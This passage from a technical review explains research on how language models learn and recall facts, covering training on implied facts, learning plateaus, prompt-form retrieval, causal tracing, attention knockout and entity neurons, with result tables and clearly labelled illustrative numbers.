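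The researchers then asked questions that required the models to use the facts. They asked which city is famous for its lion (a reversed question), which of two cities' famous animals runs faster (a comparison), and which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for (a two-step question). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the smaller LLaMA model and for Gemma.

| Model and training text | Direct | Reversed | Comparison | Two-step |
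|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, stated | 100 | 52.5 | 65.0 | 38.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, implied | 100 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 7B, stated | 100 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 7B, implied | 95.0 | 92.5 | 68.0 | 81.2 |

Both kinds of text taught the models to answer direct questions, but the implied facts helped much more with every other task except the comparison, where a guess is correct half the time and Gemma gained little. The researchers report near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions after training on implied facts, but they warn in their appendix that those scores mean little if the training text included questions in the same format.

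The advantage was smaller for real facts. On multi-step questions about recent changes to Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 61.3 percent correctly after training on plain statements and 74.6 percent after training on the implied versions.

Zhang and colleagues restored the original weights one layer after another to find which layers held the new knowledge. Direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers after training on plain statements, but depended on the lowest third of the layers after training on implied facts. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third after either kind of training. The researchers concluded that the middle layers hold co-occurrence and the lower layers hold facts.

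They also used this division to improve learning. After training a model on plain statements, they reset the upper two thirds of its layers and trained it again on the same text. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 38.8 to 51.2 percent, still far below the result for implied facts. But when they trained only the lowest third from the start, the model still learned to answer direct questions and hardly improved on two-step ones. The lower layers can therefore also hold what the researchers call co-occurrence, so the division is a tendency, not a fixed rule.

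These experiments separate knowledge a model can reason with from knowledge it can only repeat. They are weaker evidence of fact-specific recall, because Andoria has only one city, just as Kobe Bryant has only one sport. The invented countries would be closer to Obama's case if each had a more famous city that wasn't its capital.

### General statistics first, individuals later

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used biographies of invented people. Each biography gives the person's birthplace, current home, birth date, university, degree subject and employer. The researchers drew the birthplace and current home independently from the same list of 800 cities, so a model that has learned only which cities go with a person can't tell which one to give for "born in".

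The researchers trained a small 44-million-parameter model from scratch on these biographies. They had 25 sentence templates for each attribute and, for each person, held five out of training to use for testing. The model therefore couldn't answer correctly by repeating a training sentence about that person word for word.

The model learned in three stages. It quickly learned the prompt priors, meaning how common each value was for each attribute, for instance that a birthplace is one of 800 cities. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time, at the best level possible without knowing anything about individuals. With 800 equally likely cities, its loss on birthplaces (a measure of how badly it predicts them) would be the natural logarithm of 800, or about 6.7. It began to learn the facts, meaning which values belonged to which person, only after this plateau.

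The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the model was learning where to direct its attention during this time. To predict a birthplace from a name, the model has to move information from the name to the end of the prompt. Until it learns to do this, the training process can't easily trace an error in the predicted birthplace back to the name, so it adjusts the wrong parts of the model.

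They tested this by training new models with attention patterns taken from different points in an earlier model's training. The later in the plateau they took the patterns, the faster the new model learned. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the earlier model was then attending to words such as "born" instead of the name.

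In real text, some people appear far more often than others. The researchers imitated this by making the chance of seeing the *i*-th person proportional to *i* to the power of −α. With α = 0 everyone appears equally often, and with α = 1 the first person appears ten times as often as the tenth. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, because the model could learn where to attend from the people it saw often and then use the same attention patterns for everyone else. But it then learned about the rare people more slowly because it saw them less often. The model did best when it trained first on a small group and later saw everyone equally often.

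This suggests that popularity matters for two separate reasons. Text about popular subjects helps a model learn how to recall facts about any subject, but the model still has to see each rare subject often enough to learn the facts about it.

### Learning how to retrieve

A model may also learn a fact in a way that limits which prompts can retrieve it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained models in stages to separate learning a fact from learning how to retrieve it. They first trained one copy of Pythia-410M on 1,000 invented capitals written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." They trained another copy on the same capitals in five forms, including a question, a short dialogue and "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, they trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

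The researchers then tested both copies on the new capitals with eight prompts. Neither copy's training text included any of these forms except the original statement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
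| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Both copies had evidently learned the new capitals, but the first could retrieve hardly any of them when the prompt ended in a colon. Its score on the last prompt was still zero after four times as much training on the statements.

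The second copy had learned something about the form of a prompt that it could apply to later facts. The facts in the first stage mattered less. When the researchers used currencies in that stage, the model later answered 90.0 percent of the last prompts about capitals correctly. When they gave every country the wrong capital, it still answered 63.9 percent correctly.

Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the hidden state at the prompt's final token. They took this state from a prompt ending in "is" and inserted it into the copy trained only on statements while that copy processed "- Capital of X:". Accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on "The capital of X is" from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. A state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, restoring 95.1 percent of the correct answers, so the inserted state can't have been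 supplying the answer. It seems to affect whether the model can retrieve what it has learned about X.

The hidden state also affected learning. In another run of the second stage, the researchers kept the sentences the same but shifted the hidden state before each capital towards the state that other prompt forms produce. They calculated the shift from other facts and removed it before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3 percent, compared with 2.4 percent without the shift and 10.0 percent with a random shift.

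Each country again has only one city, but some further prompts give a hint about association. The copy trained only on statements gave the correct city 88.5 percent of the time after "The capital city of X is", but only 18.7 percent after "The main city of X is". If it had only associated the city with X, the two scores should have been similar. It didn't respond only to the meaning of the relation either, since it scored 35.9 percent after "The seat of government of X is". The model had learned a link between the country, the city and a particular wording.

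Practice with questions may also explain some of the advantage of training on implied facts, because Zhang and colleagues put questions into the implied text but not into the plain statements. Such practice probably doesn't explain all of the advantage, because the models trained on plain statements answered every direct question correctly but still failed most of the two-step ones.

### From invented facts to ordinary pretraining

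Large models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the long first phase of training on varied text. A popular fact appears there in many wordings, whereas Pythia was trained on each of Jang and colleagues' new capitals about eleven times in one wording. Their results therefore probably apply better to rare facts, which may appear in only one or two wordings, than to popular ones. Earlier experiments with invented facts, described in *Facts in Stats* (2025), support this. Models could learn to answer questions about facts from pretraining only if those facts had appeared there in several wordings.

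Pretraining also exposes models to different kinds of prompts. Without any practice in the first stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3 percent of the "- Capital of X:" prompts correctly, while Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B answered less than 5 percent. When Pythia-410M saw 5 percent of the new capitals in the five forms, its accuracy on the others rose from 0 to 38.1 percent. A model trained on millions of lists and tables is unlikely to fail completely just because a prompt ends in a colon, though it may still fail on less familiar forms.

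Fine-tuning may cause some of the trouble. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, it quickly lost much of what it knew about the old ones, before it had learned much about the new. Its attention patterns barely changed, and a network without attention showed the same loss in a separate experiment, which points to damage in the MLP layers. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly. The tendency to learn plain statements as co-occurrence, which Zhang and colleagues found only in fine-tuning, may be weaker in pretraining, where new facts usually appear among plenty of familiar material.

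Some of the learning dynamics appear in ordinary text. Zucchet and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, who inserted invented facts into the pretraining data of a large language model. Each exposure made the fact slightly more probable, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) examined OLMo-7B at 40 points in its pretraining and found that the model had more difficulty learning answers that were people's names than places. The suggested reason is that the text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, which leaves more candidates to choose from.

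The closest comparison between invented and natural data involves a different task, in which a model compares two entities. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) showed in controlled experiments that the make-up of the training data determines which of three learning phases appear, and when. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on natural text. Models can use heuristics more when comparing entities than when recalling a single fact, as Lehmann and colleagues showed with questions about rivers, so the phases of ordinary recall could still differ.

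## Tracing recall and guesswork through the layers

Jang and colleagues copied a single hidden state from one prompt into another, which got a model to recall capitals it had learned but couldn't retrieve. Researchers use similar replacements to find which parts of a model produce an answer. If fact-specific recall and guesswork use different parts, researchers could use this method to tell them apart even when both give the same correct answer.

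### Damaging a prompt and repairing one state

Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times, for example one about the Space Needle. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, which removes most of the information about which subject the prompt names. In one trace from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

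The third run uses the noisy subject again, but the researchers replace one hidden state with its saved clean version and let the later layers continue from there. If "Seattle" becomes more probable, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on. Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(answer, clean) − P(answer, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(answer, restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

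Meng and colleagues averaged these over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted one. When they restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token in ten neighbouring layers, roughly layers 13 to 22 of 48, the probability rose to 15.0 percent. The calculation is then:

total effect = 27.0 − 8.5 = 18.5 percentage points

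indirect effect = 15.0 − 8.5 = 6.5 percentage points

share of the loss recovered = 6.5 / 18.5 = 35 percent

They restored ten MLP layers at once because restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect. Restoring ten at the last subject token had the largest effect for MLP layers at any token. Attention at the last subject token had an average indirect effect of only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more in later layers at the prompt's final token, as expected, because the model predicts the answer from that position.

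Another test by Meng and colleagues supported the importance of the MLP layers. When they restored a clean state in an early layer but kept the later MLP outputs at the same token corrupted, the restored state lost its effect. This did not happen when they kept the attention outputs corrupted instead. They concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add properties the model has memorised about it, which attention later copies to the final token.

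This doesn't show that the model recalls specific facts. Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so it mainly finds the parts of the model that handle information about the subject. When *Relation Also Knows* (2024) added noise to the relation's words instead, the important states were at the prompt's final token, from the early layers to the middle-late ones. If the relation comes after the subject, a peak at the last subject token shows only that the model retrieves something about the subject, which it would have to do whether it recalls a specific fact or relies on associations with the subject.

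Some traces differ from the averages. For Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. In another trace, no MLP states within the subject's name had much effect, and GPT-2 XL seems to have guessed from the word "performing" in the prompt that a musician played the piano.

### Blocking the route to the answer

Causal tracing locates important information, and attention knockout shows how it moves. At each layer, attention gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much the current token draws on it. Geva and colleagues set the weights between the final token and chosen earlier tokens to zero, then measured how far the answer's probability fell. In GPT-2 XL, they did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time because information could get around a block in a single layer.

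Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent, for example from 0.50 to 0.20. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, in earlier layers. The sizes of these drops are less certain than the order in which they occur across the layers, because GPT-style models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When the researchers left that token unblocked, the largest drop for the subject was 40 percent.

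The order is the basis for the three-step account of recall, and other experiments fill in the steps:

1. **Subject enrichment.** Geva and colleagues took the 50 top vocabulary tokens at the last subject token and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Cancelling the early MLP outputs reduced it by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.
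2. **Relation propagation.** Information from the relation's words reaches the final token before information from the subject does, so the final token can use the relation to select from what the model holds about the subject.
3. **Attribute extraction.** In 68.2 percent of prompts, attention in at least one layer added an update to the final token whose top word was the model's eventual answer. With the subject blocked, this happened in 30.2 percent.

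The third step gives some evidence that the model does more than output the subject's strongest association. At the last subject token, the eventual answer ranked about 1,000th in the vocabulary on average, and attention then moved it to first place. But these rankings only approximate what a hidden state contains, and a model could still be outputting the strongest association of the right type, such as the city it most associates with Obama.

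Later studies found similar routes for other kinds of prompts. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), the subject and relation reached the final token in layers 10 to 20, whether or not the prompt was in English. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* found that the relation also changes how much various attention heads read from the subject.

A model could also follow these three steps when guessing. Geva and colleagues examined the attention heads that most often extracted answers and found that one linked "Sven" to "Swedish" and "Hiro" to "Japanese". Another head linked the "van" in Philippus van Limborch to "Amsterdam". A model could gather such cues from a name, combine them with the relation and extract a plausible country without having learned anything about the person.

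### Sorting prompts by how the model completes them

Meng and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset they built to test edits to models, and kept those that the model completed correctly. Geva and colleagues selected their prompts the same way. Saynova and colleagues argued that this criterion doesn't separate recall from other ways of reaching a correct answer, and checked the 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL.

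Of the 510 prompts that the researchers flagged for heuristics, 335 had an answer that the wording alone could suggest, 155 had one that the person's name could suggest, and 20 had both flags. Of the 365 facts unlikely to be memorised, 172 were also flagged for heuristics. That leaves about 478 prompts, or 40 percent, with a fairly popular subject and no detected heuristic. Some of those answers may be guesses too, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so the researchers couldn't check whether the answers stayed the same when the prompts were reworded.

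A flag doesn't prove that the model used a heuristic. GPT-2 XL may well have stored the fact that Apple created MacApp, even though the wording "a product created by" also suggests Apple. But some of the prompts clearly don't test recall. One prompt about the sport somebody plays ends in "the sport of ice", so "hockey" follows regardless of the subject. Prompts ending in "is affiliated with the religion of" always had the answer "Islam". For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the answer more probable. Another eight contain the word "not", including one about the field in which a medical association does not have expertise, where the answer marked correct is "medicine".

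To study recall separately, Saynova and colleagues built PrISM, which sorts prompts using three criteria. The first is whether the prompt calls for a fact and the model gives an answer of the right type, such as a place. The second is whether the answer is confident, judged by the paraphrase test described earlier. The third is whether the answer could come from a heuristic. These heuristics include prompt priors, which the researchers detect by replacing the subject with a word such as "She" or "It" and checking whether the model still ranks the answer highly.

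These criteria give four scenarios. The examples and counts are for GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | Example prompt | Answer | Why it belongs there | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Benjamin later joined a number of other | clubs | No fact is needed | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Russia | Only one wording gives this answer | 3,282 |
| Heuristics | Balo Windhair has a citizenship of | Canada | The person is invented and the wording suggests Canada | 8,352 |
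| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore | Correct for seven wordings, with no heuristic detected | 1,322 |

For exact recall, the subject's Wikipedia article also needed more than 1,000 page views. The requirements are so strict that the 1,322 prompts cover only 191 different facts. Guesses can be right, but this one is wrong, since the correct answer for Sonar Kollektiv is Berlin.

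### How recall differs from the rest

Saynova and colleagues then repeated causal tracing and attention knockout separately for each scenario. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL, and its last two columns give the largest drops in the answer's probability.

| Scenario | Middle-layer MLP peak at last subject token | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Clear | 80% | 15–45% |
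| Guesswork | Not clear | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | Not clear | Almost none | 20% at most |
| Generic text | None | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall clearly showed the peak that Meng and colleagues had found. For generic text and guesswork, the late layers at the final token mattered most. Those layers had a much smaller effect on exact recall, so a strong effect there may be a sign that the model isn't recalling a fact.

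The results support part of the earlier account. The middle MLP layers mattered for "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" but not for "Benjamin later joined a number of other", as expected if they act as a memory for facts about subjects. But the earlier results don't describe how GPT-2 XL reaches correct answers in general.

The 40 percent drop for guesswork shows that guesses can depend on the subject too. For instance, the model may have connected Sonar Kollektiv with Russia because "kollektiv" is also a Russian word.

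The result for heuristics is harder to explain. A guess based on a name has to use the name, so blocking the subject should make the guess less probable. Saynova and colleagues separated the two kinds of heuristic and found that blocking the subject lowered the probability slightly for name heuristics and raised it for prompt priors. They did not explain why the effects were small. Tokens after the name may already have picked up the nationality it suggests, so the final token could get this information from them even with the name blocked.

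### Why a mixed sample looks like recall

To see what happens when a study doesn't separate the scenarios, Saynova and colleagues combined 330 prompts for exact recall, 340 for heuristics and 330 for guesswork. Causal tracing on this sample again showed a peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, even though 67 percent of the prompts weren't for exact recall.

Part of the reason is that models tend to be more certain of answers they recall, so these answers have more probability to lose and recover. Suppose a sample has one recalled answer and two guesses, with these made-up probabilities:

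| Prompt | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Indirect effect | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.250 | 50% |
| First guess | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 10% |
| Second guess | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 10% |
| Average | | | | 0.085 | 23% |

The recalled answer accounts for 98 percent of the average indirect effect of 0.085. The last column divides each prompt's indirect effect by its total effect to put all prompts on the same scale. The recalled answer still contributes most of the average on this scale, but a smaller share than before. Saynova and colleagues found the same pattern in their mixed sample, where the peak weakened on this scale but didn't disappear.

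Mixing may also have affected the knockout results. The 60 percent drop that Geva and colleagues reported is halfway between the 80 percent for exact recall and the 40 percent for guesswork. Saynova and colleagues' check of CounterFact makes it likely that the earlier samples were mixtures, though they acknowledge that the halfway figure doesn't prove it.

The differences between scenarios are also fairly consistent from prompt to prompt. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify a prompt's scenario from its tracing results at three tokens. The network was correct for about 73 percent of new GPT-2 XL prompts, compared with 25 percent by chance. But it labelled 52 of the 250 exact-recall prompts as heuristics, so a trace can't yet reliably show whether a model recalled a particular answer.

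### What counts as exact recall

PrISM's filters miss some heuristics. They detected none in 1,771 confident answers that GPT-2 XL gave about invented subjects. These answers can't be recall, because the subjects don't exist. In some cases the model seems to have confused an invented person with a real one. For example, it gave philosophy as the field of "Nina Schopenhauer", presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

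The popularity requirement is meant to keep such cases out of the exact-recall set, but page views are only a rough guide to what is in a model's training data. A model may also fail to learn a particular fact about a person even when the training data contains a lot about them. Thomas Ong's article scored 1,418, not far above the threshold.

A bigger problem for comparing the scenarios is that the heuristics prompts are all about invented subjects, while the exact-recall prompts are about well-known ones. The middle-layer peak may therefore partly reflect whether the model recognises the subject. A better comparison would include real, well-known people about whom the model still answers from a heuristic. The model's confidence could also explain some of the difference, because the final token became more important when the researchers repeated the tracing with low-probability answers.

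PrISM also doesn't separate recall of a specific fact from association with the subject. Its filters detect cues in the name and the wording, but Singapore is probably both Thomas Ong's country of citizenship and the country a model most associates with him. When a prompt begins with the subject, as most of PrISM's factual prompts do, the state at the last subject token is the same whichever relation follows. The peak can therefore show that GPT-2 XL retrieves what it has learned about Ong, but not that it has stored a specific link between Ong, citizenship and Singapore. The exact-recall set contains only correct answers, so it can't show whether models use the same layers when they produce false ones.

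The results for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions as the GPT-2 XL results. But GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, and the study covered only seven relations, all in English.

### Whether the location is the same in other models

The best comparison between model families is *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. At the last subject token, restoring the early MLP layers had the largest effect in most GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built from them, restoring early attention also had a large effect, and in some models it had a larger effect than restoring the MLP layers. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

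Their second experiment doesn't fit this conclusion well. They restored a clean hidden state but kept the most influential attention or MLP layers corrupted, much as Meng and colleagues did. The table shows how much of the indirect effect this removed.

| Model | Attention held (%) | MLP held (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31 | 70 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11 | 89 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0 | 84 |

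By this measure, attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can get around one blocked attention layer, so they also removed attention's output at the last subject token in five neighbouring layers. In most Qwen models, the hidden state then yielded far fewer words related to the subject. But this experiment doesn't show whether the model can still give the correct answer.

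Early attention may be helping the model recognise the name instead of storing facts. The last token of a long name has to draw on the earlier ones before the model can identify the subject. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) gives this explanation for a similar early attention effect in GPT-J, where holding attention in its corrupted form also made little difference. It can't fully explain the effect in Qwen, though, because Choe and colleagues still found it with single-token subjects.

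They couldn't trace the difference to any single feature of the models, such as the number of attention heads or the size of the vocabulary. Models in the same family didn't always behave alike. GPT-2 Large also showed a strong early attention effect, and a DeepSeek model built from LLaMA behaved like LLaMA.

More recent tracing suggests that the families have more in common. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in blanked-out tokens and read the prompt in both directions. In all four, the main early effect was in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Qwen and Dream, which is based on Qwen, also showed a smaller effect of early attention. The MLP peak was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for answers the models were equally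 confident in.

Many newer models replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced two such models in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring one expert in layer 44 of 48 recovered about half as much as restoring the whole layer's expert output. In Mixtral-8x7B, no single expert stood out, and the effect depended on the pair of experts the model used. Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the final token, so they didn't test whether the peak at the last subject token also occurs in these models.

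All three comparisons used CounterFact without PrISM's filters. This matters most for Lu and colleagues, because Saynova and colleagues found the strongest effects for guesswork and generic text in late layers at the final token. The expert in Qwen3 might help the model recall facts, guess them, or both. The comparisons are better evidence that models from different families process a subject's name in similar layers than that they recall specific facts there. Models may also retrieve the same fact in several ways, as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) proposes, and the layers that matter most in a trace aren't necessarily the best ones to edit.

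## What the model holds about a subject

Causal tracing finds information about the subject at the last token of its name, but it doesn't show how the model organises that information. The model may store separate facts, with one link from Obama and "born in" to Honolulu and another from Obama and "taught law in" to Chicago. It may store these facts as a bundle, so that the name brings up Honolulu, Chicago, Harvard and the Senate together and the relation then selects one. Or a small part of the model may identify Obama and activate the whole bundle.

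If a model stores each fact about Obama as a separate link, breaking one link should remove that fact and leave the others. If it stores related attributes in a bundle, damaging part of the bundle should weaken several of them. If it reaches those facts through a single handle for Obama, disabling the handle should block recall of nearly everything about him. A model could also combine these arrangements, for example by using a handle to recognise Obama and a specific link to store his birthplace.

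### Evidence that adds up

Chughtai and colleagues' additive account of how models recall Kobe Bryant's sport shows how a bundle of associations can produce a single correct answer. The step that turns the final hidden state into token scores is nearly linear, so researchers can calculate how much each component adds to the score of a word such as "Italy". They can also split an attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

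For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads promote attributes such as Italy and Rome, and relation heads promote many countries. Mixed heads, which read from both the subject and the relation, also add to the score of "Italy", as do MLP layers at the final token, which promote many countries without favouring the correct one.

The following scores are made up. The second column combines everything that comes from the subject, and the third combines everything that comes from the relation.

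| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 82% |
| Rome | 3.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 7% |
| Spain | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7% |
| France | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4% |

To get the probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total for all candidates. Italy scores 2.5 points higher than Rome, so it is about 12 times as likely. Italy would lose to Rome, at 60 percent, if the model used only the subject's scores, and to Spain, at 45 percent, if it used only the relation's scores.

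Pythia-2.8B's components fit this description quite well. One subject head extracts a range of facts about countries, including their currencies and cities, while another extracts only "basketball". The sport heads extract nothing for Stephen Hawking. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the strongest relation heads, performance didn't fall on average, which suggests that those outputs don't depend on the subject. The model's top-ranked words also include wrong answers, both other attributes of the subject and other objects that fit the relation.

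Adding up evidence in this way doesn't require a stored link between the Colosseum, "country" and Italy, but it can fail for Obama, who is associated with more than one city. In a purely additive model, the score of an object *o* for subject *s* and relation *r* would be

score(s, r, o) = f(s, o) + g(r, o)

where *f* is the evidence from the subject and *g* is the evidence from the relation. Suppose that Obama adds 4 to Chicago and 3 to Honolulu, and that "born in" adds 3 to both. Chicago then wins by 7 to 6. The model could still answer "Honolulu" if "born in" generally favoured Honolulu over Chicago, but that preference would apply to everybody. If another person had the same two associations but was born in Chicago and taught law in Honolulu, the model would give both people the same answers, and would be wrong about at least one of them.

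To answer correctly for both, the model needs a fact-specific link, a third term h(s, r, o) that depends on the subject and relation together. Chughtai and colleagues found two places where this term could enter. The relation sometimes affects how strongly subject heads read from the subject. What mixed heads read from the relation's tokens also often favours the correct object, because information about the subject has already reached those tokens. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. But the paper's examples, such as a landmark's country or an athlete's sport, mostly have one obvious object, so they can't show how much the third term matters. The paper also used a small dataset written by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten.

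The same account may explain why models have trouble with reversed facts. Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". If an attention head reads from A and promotes B, training it doesn't create a route from B to A. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this indirect. If they are right, even an association can work in only one direction, so that the model can retrieve the object from the subject but not the subject from the object.

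### A neuron for Barack Obama

Neuroscientists have long debated whether a brain could contain a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that responds to one particular person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for similar neurons in language models. Each neuron in an MLP layer pairs one key with one value. The researchers called a neuron an entity cell if it responded to a particular subject and added information about it.

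They studied seven models and 200 popular subjects, including people, places and films. To find the cell for Donald Trump, for example, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last subject token. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they first compared each activation with its average over 399 generic prompts:

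z = (activation − generic average) / generic standard deviation

stability score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The score rewards a neuron for responding strongly and for responding by about the same amount whatever the attribute. With made-up values for two prompts, it works like this:

| Neuron | z, first prompt | z, second prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
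| Strong and steady | 10 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 81 |
| Strong but variable | 15 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The neuron with the highest score became the candidate for that subject. In Qwen2.5-7B, the candidate was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 percent of subjects. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are titles but also ordinary words. For Obama, the highest-scoring neuron was neuron 10,941 in layer 2.

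The score can't show whether the model also has neurons for separate facts. A neuron that responded to Trump only when the prompt mentioned his origin would vary between prompts and score badly. In 2022, Dai and colleagues had instead used paraphrases of a single fact to find neurons connected with it. Finding entity cells is evidence that handles exist, but not that they replace separate facts.

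Yona and colleagues then tested whether recall depended on the cells. They multiplied a cell's activation by a number that they gradually lowered from 1 to −3, and measured recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal performance and 0 is its performance with an unfamiliar name. At −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, the intervention substantially reduced recall about the cell's own subject without disrupting the model generally.

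The researchers take this as evidence that the cells are necessary. But a multiplier of 0 would switch a cell off, whereas −3 makes it subtract three times what it normally adds. The result shows that this subtraction damages recall about one subject, but it doesn't show that recall would fail without the cell.

The second test was whether activating a cell could make the model recall facts about a subject when the prompt didn't name it. The researchers replaced the subject with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the hidden state at X to the average for all the subjects. This average indicated that X was something like a person or place, but not which one. They then activated Obama's cell at the same position. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions.

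The researchers asked the model two questions about each of 131 subjects, and it answered 109 of the 262 correctly when it saw the subject's real name. On those 109 questions, the model answered correctly 63.3 percent of the time when the researchers activated the subject's neuron, and 1.8 percent of the time when they activated no neuron or a different subject's. Using more than one neuron added little: 41 of 79 subjects passed with a single neuron, and 42 passed with up to five.

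The 63.3 percent is probably somewhat optimistic because it uses the best of nine strengths tried for each subject, which went up to 200 times the normal difference from the average. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain unless the cell carries information about the particular subject. Since the same cell restored answers to different questions, it works more like an identifier for the subject than a stored fact, and the question's wording still had to determine which attribute the model gave.

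It is less certain what the handle identifies. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same cell. "FBI" and its full form also shared a cell, as did "Paris" in several scripts. This suggests that a cell represents the subject itself and not one spelling of its name. But three pairs in the researchers' list share a cell: Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end with the same word, so those cells may respond partly to that word, although Mexico and New Mexico have different cells. A shared cell could also represent what the two subjects have in common.

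The effect was much weaker outside Qwen2.5. The table shows how many of the 200 cells passed the suppression test, and how many of those also passed an injection test with up to five neurons.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the last four models, only 30 to 50 percent of alternative names led to exactly the same cell. Suppressing a cell in OLMo also harmed recall about the control subject. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same cell for 190 of the 200 subjects, so the cells evidently persist through instruction tuning.

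Among the 200 subjects, the cells were more reliable for the more popular ones. Since all 200 were popular, most of the people, places and works a model has read about may have no such cell. Yona and colleagues also used only two prompts per subject to find the cells, which they acknowledge can make the choice of cell unstable. Some subjects may therefore have a better cell that the method missed, or may depend on several neurons at once.

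### How many layers a fact needs

Even if an early neuron identifies the subject, later layers may still have to supply the facts. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg tried to find which layers must process a subject's name before the model can complete a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first looked for the earliest layer after which Merkel's name needs no further processing. To test a layer, they copied the hidden states at her name from that layer into every later one. If the model still output "German", it didn't need the later layers' processing of those tokens to produce the answer.

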